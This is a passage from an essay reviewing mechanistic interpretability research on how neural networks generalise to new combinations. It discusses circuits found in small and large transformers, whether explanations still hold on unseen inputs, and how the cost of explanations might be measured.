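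4. The decoder begins with a start marker. The RHS-Scanner Head, named after the right-hand side of the function example, gives this marker the position that the first colour there carries. That colour is pink, so the marker receives "third".
5. The Output Head uses "third" as its query. The matching key belongs to red, so the head copies red into the answer.

Steps 4 and 5 then run again from red instead of the start marker. The second colour on the right-hand side is yellow, which carries "first", and this matches blue.

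These steps don't depend on which symbols are in the question, so the same heads could answer "D S B". The network represents a symbol's place separately from its identity, even though both are superimposed in the same activations. That seems to satisfy Aydede's two conditions for a language of thought. A researcher can recover the parts, although they aren't literally side by side.

### What the ablations support

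Tang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the answer. For each of the first three colours in an answer, the Output Head gave most attention to the correct next colour over 90% of the time. They then ablated earlier heads to find which ones the Output Head relied on.

Ablating the Question-Broadcast Head and another head with a similar role removed the information about question positions in the next head. Ablating the Primitive-Pairing Head and its backup disrupted the same information at the Output Head. For the function example, the two retrieval heads alone preserved the position information when all other encoder heads were ablated, and ablating either of the two damaged it.

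In another experiment, on a problem like the one above, Tang and colleagues swapped the position information for A and B inside the Question-Broadcast Head instead of removing information. They left the Output Head's query unchanged. The Output Head's attention moved from red to blue, as their account predicts. This is stronger evidence than an ablation that only makes the network worse, because a wrong account would be unlikely to predict a specific mistake.

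Most of these tests measure where the Output Head attends or whether positions are still readable, not whether the final answer is right. Tang and colleagues admit they couldn't completely control the predicted colours, because several heads do similar jobs and they would have had to change them all together.

The paper also summarises the circuit in short pseudocode, which covers only attention heads. It omits the backup heads and the feedforward part of each layer, or MLP, which transforms the activations at each position separately. The comparison of positions in step 3 is a hypothesis about what the network does with the information from the two retrieval heads. The pseudocode also starts with the relevant function already chosen. A real problem contains two to four functions, and the RHS-Scanner Head seems to attend to the right-hand sides of several at once, so something else must select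 the relevant one. The pseudocode is therefore a good explanation of how the network moves information around, but it isn't a complete replacement for the network.

### Addition with variables

*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) studies a network that has to combine two different skills. In a typical problem, "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", the network has to find the value of b and then add 19 to it. The addition is modulo 59, so 50 + 20 is 11.

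The training set left out about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. If 1 + 3 was missing, so were problems that led to it through a variable, such as "c = 1, c + 3". Some variables never appeared first in a training sum, and some never appeared second. Testing variables in these new positions resembles Hadley's strong level. The network got 99.4% right on the missing pairs and 99.6% on the new positions.

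Addition makes the new positions somewhat easier, because the network may have seen 14 + b, which has the same answer as b + 14. Pruthi and colleagues would call the two equivalent. The network may also have seen many of the missing pairs in reverse, since the rule for removing 1 + 3 doesn't seem to remove 3 + 1. But the network could learn all the sums of two plain numbers from about a quarter of the pairs. If that quarter was chosen at random, most of the missing sums weren't in the training data in reverse either, so the network must have learned more than to reverse familiar sums.

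The transformer has two layers with one attention head each, and an MLP only after the second. In the first layer, attention copies each variable's name to the number after it, so 17 carries the label b. It also copies the two items to add, here b and 19, to the equals sign. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the number whose label matches b and retrieves 17. The MLP then adds 17 and 19.

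It does so with waves. The input to one of its units, for the numbers n and m, has the form

h(n, m) = cos(2πkn/59 + α) + cos(2πkm/59 + β)

where k is the unit's frequency and α and β shift the two waves. Numbers that wrap round after 58 are like marks on a clock face, so waves that repeat every 59 steps suit them well. The output weights combine the units so that their waves reinforce one another at the correct sum. Other researchers had already found this method in networks that do only modular addition.

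To test the addition step, Exoo and colleagues fed the MLP just the two numbers' contributions, without the rest of the network. It got all but two of the 3,481 possible sums right (99.94%). Probes couldn't predict the answer from the activations just before the MLP but could from those just after it. The MLP received nearly the same input whether a problem gave the numbers directly or through variables, so both kinds of problem use the same addition mechanism.

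The evidence for the retrieval step comes from attention patterns and weights, not from ablations. Exoo and colleagues analysed only one training run in detail, using an architecture they had simplified to make it easier to study. Even so, this case links the mechanism to generalisation unusually closely. Until about step 14,500 of training, the network failed when b was the second number, an arrangement missing from its training data. The equals sign attended too weakly to b to retrieve b's value. Over the next 1,500 steps this attention strengthened, and accuracy on those problems rose with it. A second run had the same kind of weakness when a different variable, k, was the first number.

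### Structure without the steps

These are detailed studies of individual networks. Other researchers have compared many networks to find out whether the ones that generalise have something in common, but their tests usually reveal much less about the mechanism.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, 2025) trained plain feedforward networks to imitate functions made from a few shared modules, similar to those Kobayashi and colleagues used. Larger networks and more training functions improved performance on new combinations, as long as the training set covered the modules well. This fits what Uselis and colleagues found with images, since each additional function was a new combination rather than another example of an old one.

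They specified the modules in six ways, some much less direct than others, and trained linear decoders to read off the modules and their amounts. The table gives the results on new combinations for three of the six ways. The figures are R² scores, where always predicting the average would score 0.

| How the network receives the task | Modules readable from the input | Modules readable from the third hidden layer | Accuracy on new combinations |
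|---|---|---|---|
| List of modules and amounts | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| The same list, scrambled by another network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Examples of the function's inputs and outputs | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The networks that generalised had therefore turned even indirect descriptions into a form from which a linear decoder could recover the modules. In networks that failed to generalise, the modules were harder to decode, even when the input was the plain list. Across different sizes and training sets, how well the modules could be decoded accounted for 84% to 100% of the variation in generalisation.

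Redhardt and colleagues also prove that if a network generalises, some decoder can identify the modules. For example, if the network is right 99% of the time and no two functions agree on 80% or more of their inputs, some decoder can identify the modules at least 90% of the time. This is not very surprising, because one could identify the function from the network's answers. The theorem doesn't imply that the decoder is linear or that the network contains a separate part for each module. The evidence for linear codes comes from the experiments.

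Kobayashi and colleagues found that good decoding isn't enough for generalisation either. Even when a network does generalise, a decoder only shows which parts the network represents. It doesn't show how the network combines those parts, so it can't produce an account like the five steps above.

The same paper looks for this pattern in four image generators, using prompts such as a panda that has melons for eyes and wears a Hawaiian shirt. The generators succeeded more often on the types of prompt whose parts were easier to decode from their activations, and the relationship explained 49% to 76% of the variation. But this may only be because some types of prompt are harder both to draw and to decode.

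Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, looked for structure in attention. The training sequences came from an artificial grammar that expands one symbol into several, then expands each of those, and so on. Liu scored each layer by how much its attention varied with the tokens' places in this hierarchy. When the rules had to carry over to sequences with different statistics, the first layer scored highest in transformers that predict the next token, and the last layer scored highest in transformers that fill in missing tokens using context on both sides.

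Liu argues that specialisation supports generalisation and may even be necessary for it. The timing is only partly consistent with this. Average specialisation rose from about 0.1 to between 0.5 and 0.6 in the first 5,000 steps, when the networks were mostly memorising. It then levelled off, and in the next-token models it fell slightly as they began to handle new combinations of rules. Liu suggests that the work was becoming concentrated in fewer layers. Without ablations, there is no way to tell whether the specialised layers caused the improvement. Liu also says the two kinds of model perform equally well, citing a top score of 0.51 for each in the hardest condition, but those scores measure specialisation, not accuracy.

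### Looking for phrases in language models

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, tested whether language models assemble words from their pieces and phrases from words, layer by layer. They used eight models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. At a chosen layer, they merged the activations for all the pieces of a word, or all the words of a phrase, into one. Merging them should do little harm if the model already treats the word or phrase as a unit. The models had to name a word from its definition, give a synonym or give a more general term, and each was tested only on questions it had answered correctly before the merging.

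Averaging the tokens within each word at the start of Llama 3 8B lowered its accuracy on definitions by 25%. The drop was 6% a quarter of the way through the layers and 2% at the end. In Gemma 2B, the drops at the same points were 24%, 16% and 11%, but accuracy fell by 31% three quarters of the way through. Doing the same to phrases generally lowered accuracy more. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that the models compose meaning across many layers and tokens rather than at any one layer.

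That conclusion is plausible, but the method makes it hard to be sure. The small drops near the end may only mean that the model has already moved what it needs to the position where it produces the answer. Averaging can also create activations the model never encounters in normal use. To check for this, they merged random groups of tokens instead. A quarter of the way through GPT-2 Large, accuracy after fine-tuning was 92% when the groups were words and 37% when they were random. They take this as evidence that the damage reflects linguistic structure, but it also suggests that the model already treats words as units to some extent. In another control, they copied the merged activations back into every original position and accuracy fell to 10%, so the result evidently depends heavily on how the merged information is returned to the network.

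This study is evidence against one simple view, that the phrases a parser identifies become stable units at a particular layer. It doesn't show that models generalise without readable parts, because it doesn't test new combinations.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for the intermediate answer in two-step problems. To give the birth year of a film's director, for example, one would normally identify the director first. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers to show which words those activations would make most likely. When Llama 3 3B was asked for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, the English opposite usually appeared in these intermediate results. When it was asked for a director's birth year, the director's name almost never appeared, even when the answer was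 right. A second decoding method and a set of interventions supported this difference.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the intermediate answer tended to be missing when the model's word representations already linked question and answer by a roughly constant shift, which a person can describe in one line. A mechanism that skips the intermediate answer may therefore still be readable, with fewer parts than the researcher expected. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the two-step method to generalise better, but they didn't test this.

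### Circuits in larger models

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found a fairly compact circuit in Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, much larger than the model Tang and colleagues studied. In a typical problem, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, someone swaps their contents, and the model has to say what is in Box R. The models seem to leave their original record of the boxes in place and apply the swap only when asked about a box, rather than updating the record straight after the swap. The question about R leads them to S's original entry, which contains the sock.

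In one model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to pick the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. Oh and Demberg also replaced the attention pattern of one group of heads with the pattern from a problem whose answer was in a different position. This strongly favoured the object in that position in the original problem, not the object from the other problem, so these heads seem to carry the answer's position rather than the object.

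The problems probably included many unfamiliar combinations of boxes and objects, but nobody knows exactly what was in these models' training data. The circuit also differs between model families. In Gemma models, the information linking a box to its object is clear in both the queries and the keys, while in Llama models it is mainly in the keys.

Models can also differ in how they do the same task. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three models with about a billion active parameters on four tasks. One task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to" with "Mary". An earlier study of GPT-2 had identified attention heads that attend to the right name and copy it. In Pythia 1B, ablating the heads that looked like these raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, whereas ablating heads that attend to the previous token lowered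 it by 82 points. In OLMo 1B, the most important heads attended to the repeated name, "John". The name-copying heads mattered most only in the third model, OLMoE.

The name-copying heads in Pythia did contribute to the answer. When Xu ablated them together with the heads that attend to the repeated name, accuracy fell by 53 points and "John" became the model's more likely answer. So a head can look as if it does the right job without being the main cause of the answer, and it can seem unnecessary because another part of the network does the same job. Across all twelve pairs of task and model, no two pairs shared a main circuit that had a similar effect in both.

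Training data may explain some of this variety. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models had to match colours with shapes, and they used two different mechanisms, both of which are readable. Models trained only on text found the answer by matching positions in a list, while models also trained on images copied the colour into the representation of its shape.

### Why a mechanism may stay unread

When researchers can't read the mechanism that lets a network generalise, the mechanism may have no compact form, their tools may miss it, or nobody may have studied it enough.

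The last possibility is the easiest to test, because someone can do the analysis. Finding the circuit for inferring functions took a great deal of manual effort even in a four-layer network, and Tang and colleagues say larger models will need more automated methods. Given Xu's results, explaining one model may not save much work on the next. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. But failing to find a mechanism after a modest effort is very weak evidence that there was none to find.

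There is direct evidence that tools can miss structure. When Redhardt and colleagues described functions by examples, a linear decoder trained on the input predicted the modules less accurately than always guessing the average, although the input contained everything needed to identify them. By the network's third layer, the same kind of decoder could identify them well. Researchers who had decoded only the input might have concluded that the modules weren't there.

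One way to tell whether a tool is bad or the mechanism is missing is to test the tool on a network whose mechanism is already known, such as one designed by hand. If the tool fails there, its failure on another network is only weak evidence that the mechanism is missing. It also helps to use several tools on the same network, as Khandelwal and Pavlick did, but the tools may all miss the same things. Khandelwal and Pavlick acknowledge that their tools can decode only some of what a model represents.

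Showing that a mechanism has no compact form is much harder than showing that it has one. A readable circuit is a compact form for the behaviour it explains, and such circuits explain most of what the small transformers above do. A failed search can only rule out particular forms, such as phrases that become units at a single layer. Even a very thorough search couldn't settle the question, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest description of a computation.

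There is also a limit to how disorganised a generalising network can be. If it gives correct answers to far more combinations than its parameters could store one by one, it must encode those answers more compactly than a list would. Redhardt and colleagues prove that, for their family of functions, a feedforward network can approximate every combination with a number of units that grows only linearly with the number of modules. However, even a compact encoding could contain millions of numbers, far too many for a person to follow.

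## Do explanations of a network still hold on unseen combinations?

Researchers find a circuit, or any other explanation of a network, by studying particular inputs. Whether the explanation still holds on new combinations is a separate question from whether the network generalises to them. Duneau's model, for example, generalised poorly to longer stories, but the explanation that it was answering "Is somebody in the park?" roughly predicted its mistakes on them. A network can also get new combinations right by means that the explanation leaves out, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on explanations.

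Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, looked for such cases. They trained small transformers, simplified one part of each using methods common in interpretability research, and put the simplified part back. The result was a working network that used only what the explanation covers, which they could compare with the original on new data. They cite a 2021 paper on the language model BERT as an earlier warning that methods based on particular examples can create illusions.

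### A network that matches brackets

Most of the experiments used strings of nested brackets similar to those used by Sharma and colleagues. The network reads a string from left to right and predicts the next bracket. After `{[]`, for example, any closing bracket has to be `}`.

The tests differ from the training strings in several ways. This table illustrates them for a small language with three types of bracket, where the training strings have at most two levels of nesting.

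| Strings | Example | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Training | `(){}` | |
| Seen structure | `[]()` | Only the types of bracket |
| Unseen structure | `{[]}({})` | The order of opening and closing |
| Unseen depth | `(){[{}]}` | A third level of nesting |

The real training set had 200,000 strings, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten levels deep. Friedman and colleagues scored only closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets.

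The transformer had two layers with one attention head each. Its first layer seems to work out how deeply nested each position is, and its second uses this depth to find the unmatched opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues tried three simplifications of the second layer's attention:

- Keep only a few directions. Each query and key is a list of 32 numbers. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds the directions along which the queries and keys from 1,000 training strings vary most. The simplified network ignores the rest.
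- Sort the queries and keys into clusters, then replace each one with the centre of its cluster.
- Make attention all-or-nothing, so that the head attends only to the best-matching position. This version doesn't depend on any data.

All of these make the head easier to understand. For instance, plotting the queries and keys along the strongest directions shows that they line up by depth, much as they would in a hand-written algorithm for this task.

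### Accurate on familiar structures

When reduced to four directions in its queries and keys, the simplified network made nearly all the same predictions as the original on seen structures. On unseen structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from the original's. The rest of the queries and keys therefore mattered, which a test on seen structures alone would not have shown. Clustering had the same problem, and both simplifications made the network look worse at generalising than it was.

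On deeper nesting, the original network got about 75% of the brackets right. A version with eight directions did poorly at levels 11 and 12 in some cases that the original handled. A version with all-or-nothing attention matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. In deep strings, the original often attended most to the right bracket but spread too much attention over others. The all-or-nothing version ignored those other brackets, so an explanation based on it would overestimate how well the original handles deeper nesting.

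The strings with seen structures all had at most 30 brackets, because long structures hardly ever repeat, so length may explain part of the difference between the results for seen and unseen structures. It doesn't explain all of it, since the simplifications also made errors on short strings with unseen structures. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh strings in the same way as the training strings, almost all had new structures, and the results were nearly identical to those for long unseen structures. The simplifications therefore failed even on ordinary new data from the same source.

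### Computer code and SCAN

Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often this changed the prediction, counting only characters that the original model predicted correctly. Predictions changed more often in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in new Java functions. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no such gap, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues to the correct bracket.

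The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Keeping 16 of one head's 64 directions left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java and as few as 61% in an unseen language. The head seems to belong to a circuit for continuing repeated patterns, and this circuit apparently relies on more of the head's directions in unseen languages.

The result was more encouraging on SCAN's "jump" test. With extra verbs in its training data, a transformer got about 99% of the new "jump" commands right, and simplifying its attention heads did not do noticeably more damage on these than on familiar commands. Friedman and colleagues point to earlier work in which networks that passed this test represented "jump" much like the other verbs, so a simplification that suits "run twice" should also suit "jump twice". On longer commands, where the network got only about 60%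 right, simplification did slightly more damage than on familiar ones.

So explanations don't always fail on new combinations. But these networks are all small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit at once might do more damage.

### Why a weak direction can matter

Suppose a network recommends films using two activations. Two critics each add 5 or −5 to the first activation, and the audience adds 1 or −1 to the second. The network recommends a film if the activations add up to more than zero. In the familiar films, the critics always agree.

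| Film | First activation (critics) | Second activation (audience) | Original network | First activation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 1 | 11, yes | 10, yes |
| Familiar | 10 | −1 | 9, yes | 10, yes |
| Familiar | −10 | 1 | −9, no | −10, no |
| Familiar | −10 | −1 | −11, no | −10, no |
| New | 0 | 1 | 1, yes | 0, undecided |
| New | 0 | −1 | −1, no | 0, undecided |

Among the familiar films, the first activation has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, so the first accounts for 100/101 of the variation, or about 99%. An analyst who keeps only the first activation reproduces every recommendation and may well conclude that the network ignores the audience. The new films combine familiar ratings in a new way. The critics disagree, so their ratings cancel out and the audience's rating determines the recommendation. The original network applies its usual rule, but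 the simplified one has no information left on which to base a recommendation.

Friedman and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gaps they found, and both apply here. First, the analyst chose the direction using data in which the audience never made a difference. More varied data might not have helped, because the first activation still accounts for about 98.5% of the variation when the analyst adds the two new films to the other four. Second, the later steps can depend heavily on a direction that varies little. A feature may vary little because it was rare in training, and still be essential on new inputs.

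### Circuits outside the data that produced them

Circuits can have the same problem in larger models. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested them in three language models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. They made several versions of each of four tasks by changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of item, without changing the underlying task. They used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each version, then tested that circuit on 200 prompts from another version and compared it with the other version's own circuit.

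Only 43 of the 136 pairs of circuits transferred in both directions. In 86 pairs, only one circuit worked on the other's prompts, and in seven, neither did. In one task, each prompt lists objects and the boxes they are in, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to say what one of the boxes contains. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit found with questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A score of 1 means the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. By contrast, every circuit for continuing a repeated sequence transferred.

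Rai and colleagues take the failures as evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for the same task. That is plausible, especially for the seven pairs that failed in both directions, but the circuits compared here contained only the top 5% of each model's connections. A circuit could fail because the 5% cutoff removed connections that matter more in the other version, even if the model uses one larger mechanism for both versions.

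Finding circuits from more varied prompts improves coverage but can make the explanation worse. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic with questions about boxes, they got one circuit that scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. It consisted almost entirely of connections from the circuits found for each task separately, and the arithmetic circuit alone scored −0.17 on boxes. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's good scores might mistake two mechanisms for one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) also reports cases in which, of circuits of equal size, the one with the better standard score does worse on held-out behaviour.

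### Sparse autoencoders on held-out combinations

Many researchers now look for a network's parts with sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions and rewrite each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers try to name each direction, or feature, from the inputs that activate it. These features don't always generalise to new data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examines why classifiers built on such features did worse when the data changed. Removing features that reflected accidental patterns in the training data helped only a little, and the main problem seemed to be that the features themselves did not generalise.

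In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested new combinations directly. They generated artificial activations, so they knew which concepts made up each one. Each activation vector was the sum of the directions for a few active concepts, and there were more concepts overall than dimensions, which is called superposition. In the simplest version, the training data included concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data paired concept 1 with concept 3. A classifier had to judge whether concept 1 was strongly active.

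The activations contained enough information to identify the concepts in unseen combinations. Given the true dictionary, a method that searches for the best combination of concepts separately for each input reached about 97% accuracy on the held-out combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. Sparse autoencoders did worse than this method, even with more training data. They had no consistent advantage over an ordinary linear probe on the activations, which also performed poorly. The theorem of Uselis and colleagues about linear codes doesn't apply here, because it requires enough dimensions to keep the parts separate.

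A sparse autoencoder learns both a dictionary of directions and a quick way of choosing from it. To find the cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the dictionary but chose the directions by the slower search. The results hardly improved, because many of the learned directions were wrong. With up to 500 concepts, an older method of learning the dictionary reached 92% on held-out combinations, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With thousands of concepts, this method also learned poor directions.

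This experiment comes closest to testing unseen combinations, but it uses artificial data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried the methods on two real language models, but only on familiar kinds of text, because no public benchmark withholds combinations of natural-language concepts. In Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for the older method, 95.6% for the linear probe and 94.6% for the sparse autoencoder. It is still unclear how badly sparse autoencoders fail on new combinations in real models.

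### Explanations for a stated range

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that an explanation doesn't have to hold everywhere if it is meant to cover only a single, precisely defined behaviour of a single system. But they think people hardly ever want to understand only that. Researchers observe a small sample of what a network does and want to know what it will do next, often on a task whose limits nobody has specified.

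They illustrate this with a child who sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. A child who succeeds might have an internal state that means "these two are the same". If the child can tell up from down but fails when arrows replace the faces, the state meant at most "the same" within some limited domain. The explanation was still of some use, but its label was too broad.

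This seems the right way to treat the circuits that Rai and colleagues studied. One circuit works on the first object but not the eighth, so "the circuit for finding an object in a box" is too broad a name for it. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by the connections that matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. This separated the two versions of the task in all seven pairs where each version's circuit had failed on the other version. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than random grouping.

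Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, also let the explanation vary with the input. They studied GPT-2 Small after training it to add three numbers. No simple explanation of its middle layers, such as "the model has already added the first two numbers", fitted every input. They therefore assigned different explanations to different inputs and left some inputs unexplained. The more accurate they required the explanations to be, the fewer inputs they could explain.

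It is also possible to prove that a circuit holds over a range. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require that

‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of a studied input

where G is the network's output, C is the circuit's and δ is the largest difference allowed. They feed the same input to the network and the circuit, and a verification program checks the whole region instead of a sample of points. Circuits found by sampling could fail after tiny changes to the input. These proofs cover small alterations to known images in small vision models, so they don't extend to a familiar object in an unfamiliar arrangement.

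### Predicting what a network will do

An explanation stated to hold only for a certain range of inputs may predict nothing about new combinations outside that range. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify bracket strings. The positive examples were properly nested, and the negative ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify all of these strings correctly either by checking the nesting or by only counting the brackets.

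The new strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, as in `())(`. Some networks rejected them and some accepted them. A few classified them by the first bracket alone, although that rule would have misclassified half of the negative training examples. A perfectly accurate account of how those networks handled familiar strings could still have been wrong about the new ones.

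Li and colleagues could still predict a lot about how networks would handle new strings by examining them on familiar ones. Some networks had an attention head that distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions, and these networks usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. But ablating the attention patterns showed that one common type of these heads had been suppressing the rule, so the head indicated that a network had learned the rule but was not the mechanism that applied it.

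The ablations lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had substantial effects on new ones. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24, so ablating a component on familiar inputs may reveal little about what it does on new combinations.

To predict from signs like these, Li and colleagues needed many networks whose behaviour on new strings they could check. With a single large model, researchers can instead check whether an explanation holds for each new input. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3 8B in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. The proposed explanation is that the model compares the price with each limit and combines the results.

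Huang and colleagues predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly. They take the activations from that question that should contain the result of a comparison and insert them into familiar questions that the model answered correctly. If the answers change as the explanation predicts, they infer that the model is using the same mechanism on the new question and will get it right. They score these predictions by how often a correct answer ranks above a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. When they changed the currency format, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.86, while the score for a probe trained to predict correctness from the end of the prompt fell from 0.96 to 0.63.

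The method gave the best predictions on eight of ten such tests. It requires a good explanation in advance, and its advantage was smaller on general-knowledge questions, where researchers understand little of the mechanism. Most of the tests changed things like wording, spelling or language instead of recombining the parts of the task, so they don't show how well the method would work on combinations like "jump twice".

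## Does a simpler decomposition make a network understandable to people?

An explanation could hold on every new combination and still not help anyone understand the network. A complete list of a network's weights is enough to predict every output, yet nobody understands the network from reading it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability a strange science because researchers know everything about a network's arithmetic and still can't say how it works. An analyst can group that arithmetic into parts in countless ways, most of them as hard to understand as the list of weights. A natural way to choose among them is to prefer the simplest. Gauderis and colleagues do this by setting two conditions that an explanation must meet, then ranking the ones that meet both from simplest to most complex.

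### Two conditions on an explanation

The first condition is that the label a part gets from its place in the structure must agree with the label it gets from what it does. For example, if someone labels a box "colour detector" because it lies between an image and a colour word, but the box responds to brightness, the label doesn't meet the condition. The condition also implies that two parts that compute the same function must get the same explanation, wherever they are in the structure.

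The second condition is faithfulness, which Gauderis and colleagues check part by part. Someone who has only the explanation of a part should be able to rebuild something close to it:

distance(f, f rebuilt from its explanation) ≤ ε for every part f

Here ε is the largest error the analyst will accept. Gauderis and colleagues argue that if every part's error is within ε, the whole must be right too. This is true when ε is zero, but when ε is larger, small errors can add up, as they did for repeated turns in the 2024 DisCoCirc model.

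The result also depends on which inputs are used to measure the distance. In a short abstract on creative systems, Gauderis and colleagues require explanations to remain faithful outside the familiar data, because explanations can fail on new data.

These conditions do not specify how to divide the network, and existing methods restrict the choice to different degrees. A researcher who studies attention heads uses the network's own divisions and will miss a mechanism that spans several heads. Replacing each component with a more readable one allows finer parts but still misses patterns that span several components. If the parts only have to reproduce the network's overall output, a researcher can choose almost any parts, but some may correspond to nothing in the original network.

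### What an explanation costs

For explanations that meet both conditions, the cost in bits is

total cost = wiring + parts + relating the parts to human concepts

The first two terms make up the representation cost, which depends only on the model, while the last term, the interpretation cost, depends on the reader.

Gauderis and colleagues calculate the representation cost of their animal and colour classifier, which takes 64 input features. They count 16 bits for each box or wire and 8 bits for each number inside a box.

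| Division of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Numbers inside | Representation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided block | 3 × 16 = 48 | 256 × 8 = 2,048 | 2,096 |
| A shared block that feeds an animal part and a colour part | 10 × 16 = 160 | 208 × 8 = 1,664 | 1,824 |
| The same, without the link from the shared block to the colour part | 9 × 16 = 144 | 200 × 8 = 1,600 | 1,744 |

The last step works because the colour part wasn't really using the shared block. Removing the link shortens the description and shows that the model handles animal and colour separately.

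Even this half of the calculation depends on how many bits the analyst assigns to each box or wire. At 75 bits each instead of 16, the undivided block would need the fewest bits of the three, with 2,273 against 2,275 for the separated version, although Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact values matter less than the direction of the change. The more bits assigned to wiring, the more the calculation favours large opaque blocks over many tiny parts.

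### When compression helps

A shorter model isn't always easier to understand, so Gauderis and colleagues add a test, the parsimony criterion. A compression improves the explanation if and only if

fall in representation cost ≥ rise in interpretation cost

Suppose a model that names coloured shapes takes 2,000 bits to describe and 600 bits to relate to human concepts (both numbers are invented). One compression divides the model into a colour part and a shape part, so there are more parts to label, but each label is simple. Another uses the same few units for both colour and shape, in combinations that people can't interpret without a decoding key.

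| | Representation cost | Interpretation cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2,000 | 600 | 2,600 |
| Separate colour and shape parts | 1,500 | 700 | 2,200 |
| Shared units with a decoding key | 1,200 | 1,700 | 2,900 |

The separate parts pass because they save 500 bits and add 100. The shared units give the shortest model of the three, but they fail because they save 800 bits and add 1,100. Networks may well share units in a similar way when they store more concepts than they have dimensions. Gauderis and colleagues give an example of such a case, in which compression replaces parts that match concepts in a simple linear way with parts that don't.

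The interpretation costs in the table are invented because nobody knows how to measure them. They depend on the reader's goals, existing concepts and ability to calculate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, describes the measurement of simplicity as an open question for interpretability. Bits may not be the right unit, because standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original document but harder for a person to read.

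The total is also only an upper limit on the length of the shortest possible explanation. It falls when someone finds a shorter way to explain the model, even if the model itself has not become simpler.

### Assuming that people can understand what works

In practice, researchers mostly reduce the representation cost and hope that the interpretation cost doesn't rise. This hope rests on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism, which in its general form is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. Gauderis and colleagues use a weaker version, which covers only most of the important behaviour of such networks, up to some level of complexity.

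The argument for optimism is that networks generalise by exploiting regularities in the world, and people's concepts exist because they capture regularities in the same world, so a network that generalises well should often rely on things people can recognise. The small transformers that researchers have explained in detail fit this argument fairly well. The one that adds numbers with waves doesn't add as a person would, but someone who knows some trigonometry can follow its method.

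There is also evidence that a simpler decomposition may not make a network understandable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves note that networks often rely on concepts that aren't obvious to people. In Perkins's experiment, networks learned a code with mixed-up letters fairly quickly, while people could hardly extend it. But those people weren't given an explanation. Perkins knew the rule and could write it down, so although people couldn't discover it from examples, they might have understood it if it had been explained to them.

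Researchers have mostly explained small networks or behaviours they expected to be able to explain, so we can't infer from their successes how much of a large model people could understand. Optimism seems a reasonable working assumption, but there is little evidence for it.

The formal results (the two conditions, the upper limit and the parsimony criterion) would hold even if people could understand nothing about any network. But the practical expectation that compression alone will usually produce readable parts depends on optimism.

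Gauderis and colleagues prove that every compression passes the parsimony criterion if the coding scheme gives shorter descriptions only to models that are at least as easy to interpret. This condition assumes nearly all of the conclusion, because under such a scheme compression can't make a model harder to interpret, so any reduction in description length is enough to pass. Researchers would have to test a real coding scheme on people to find out whether it meets the condition.

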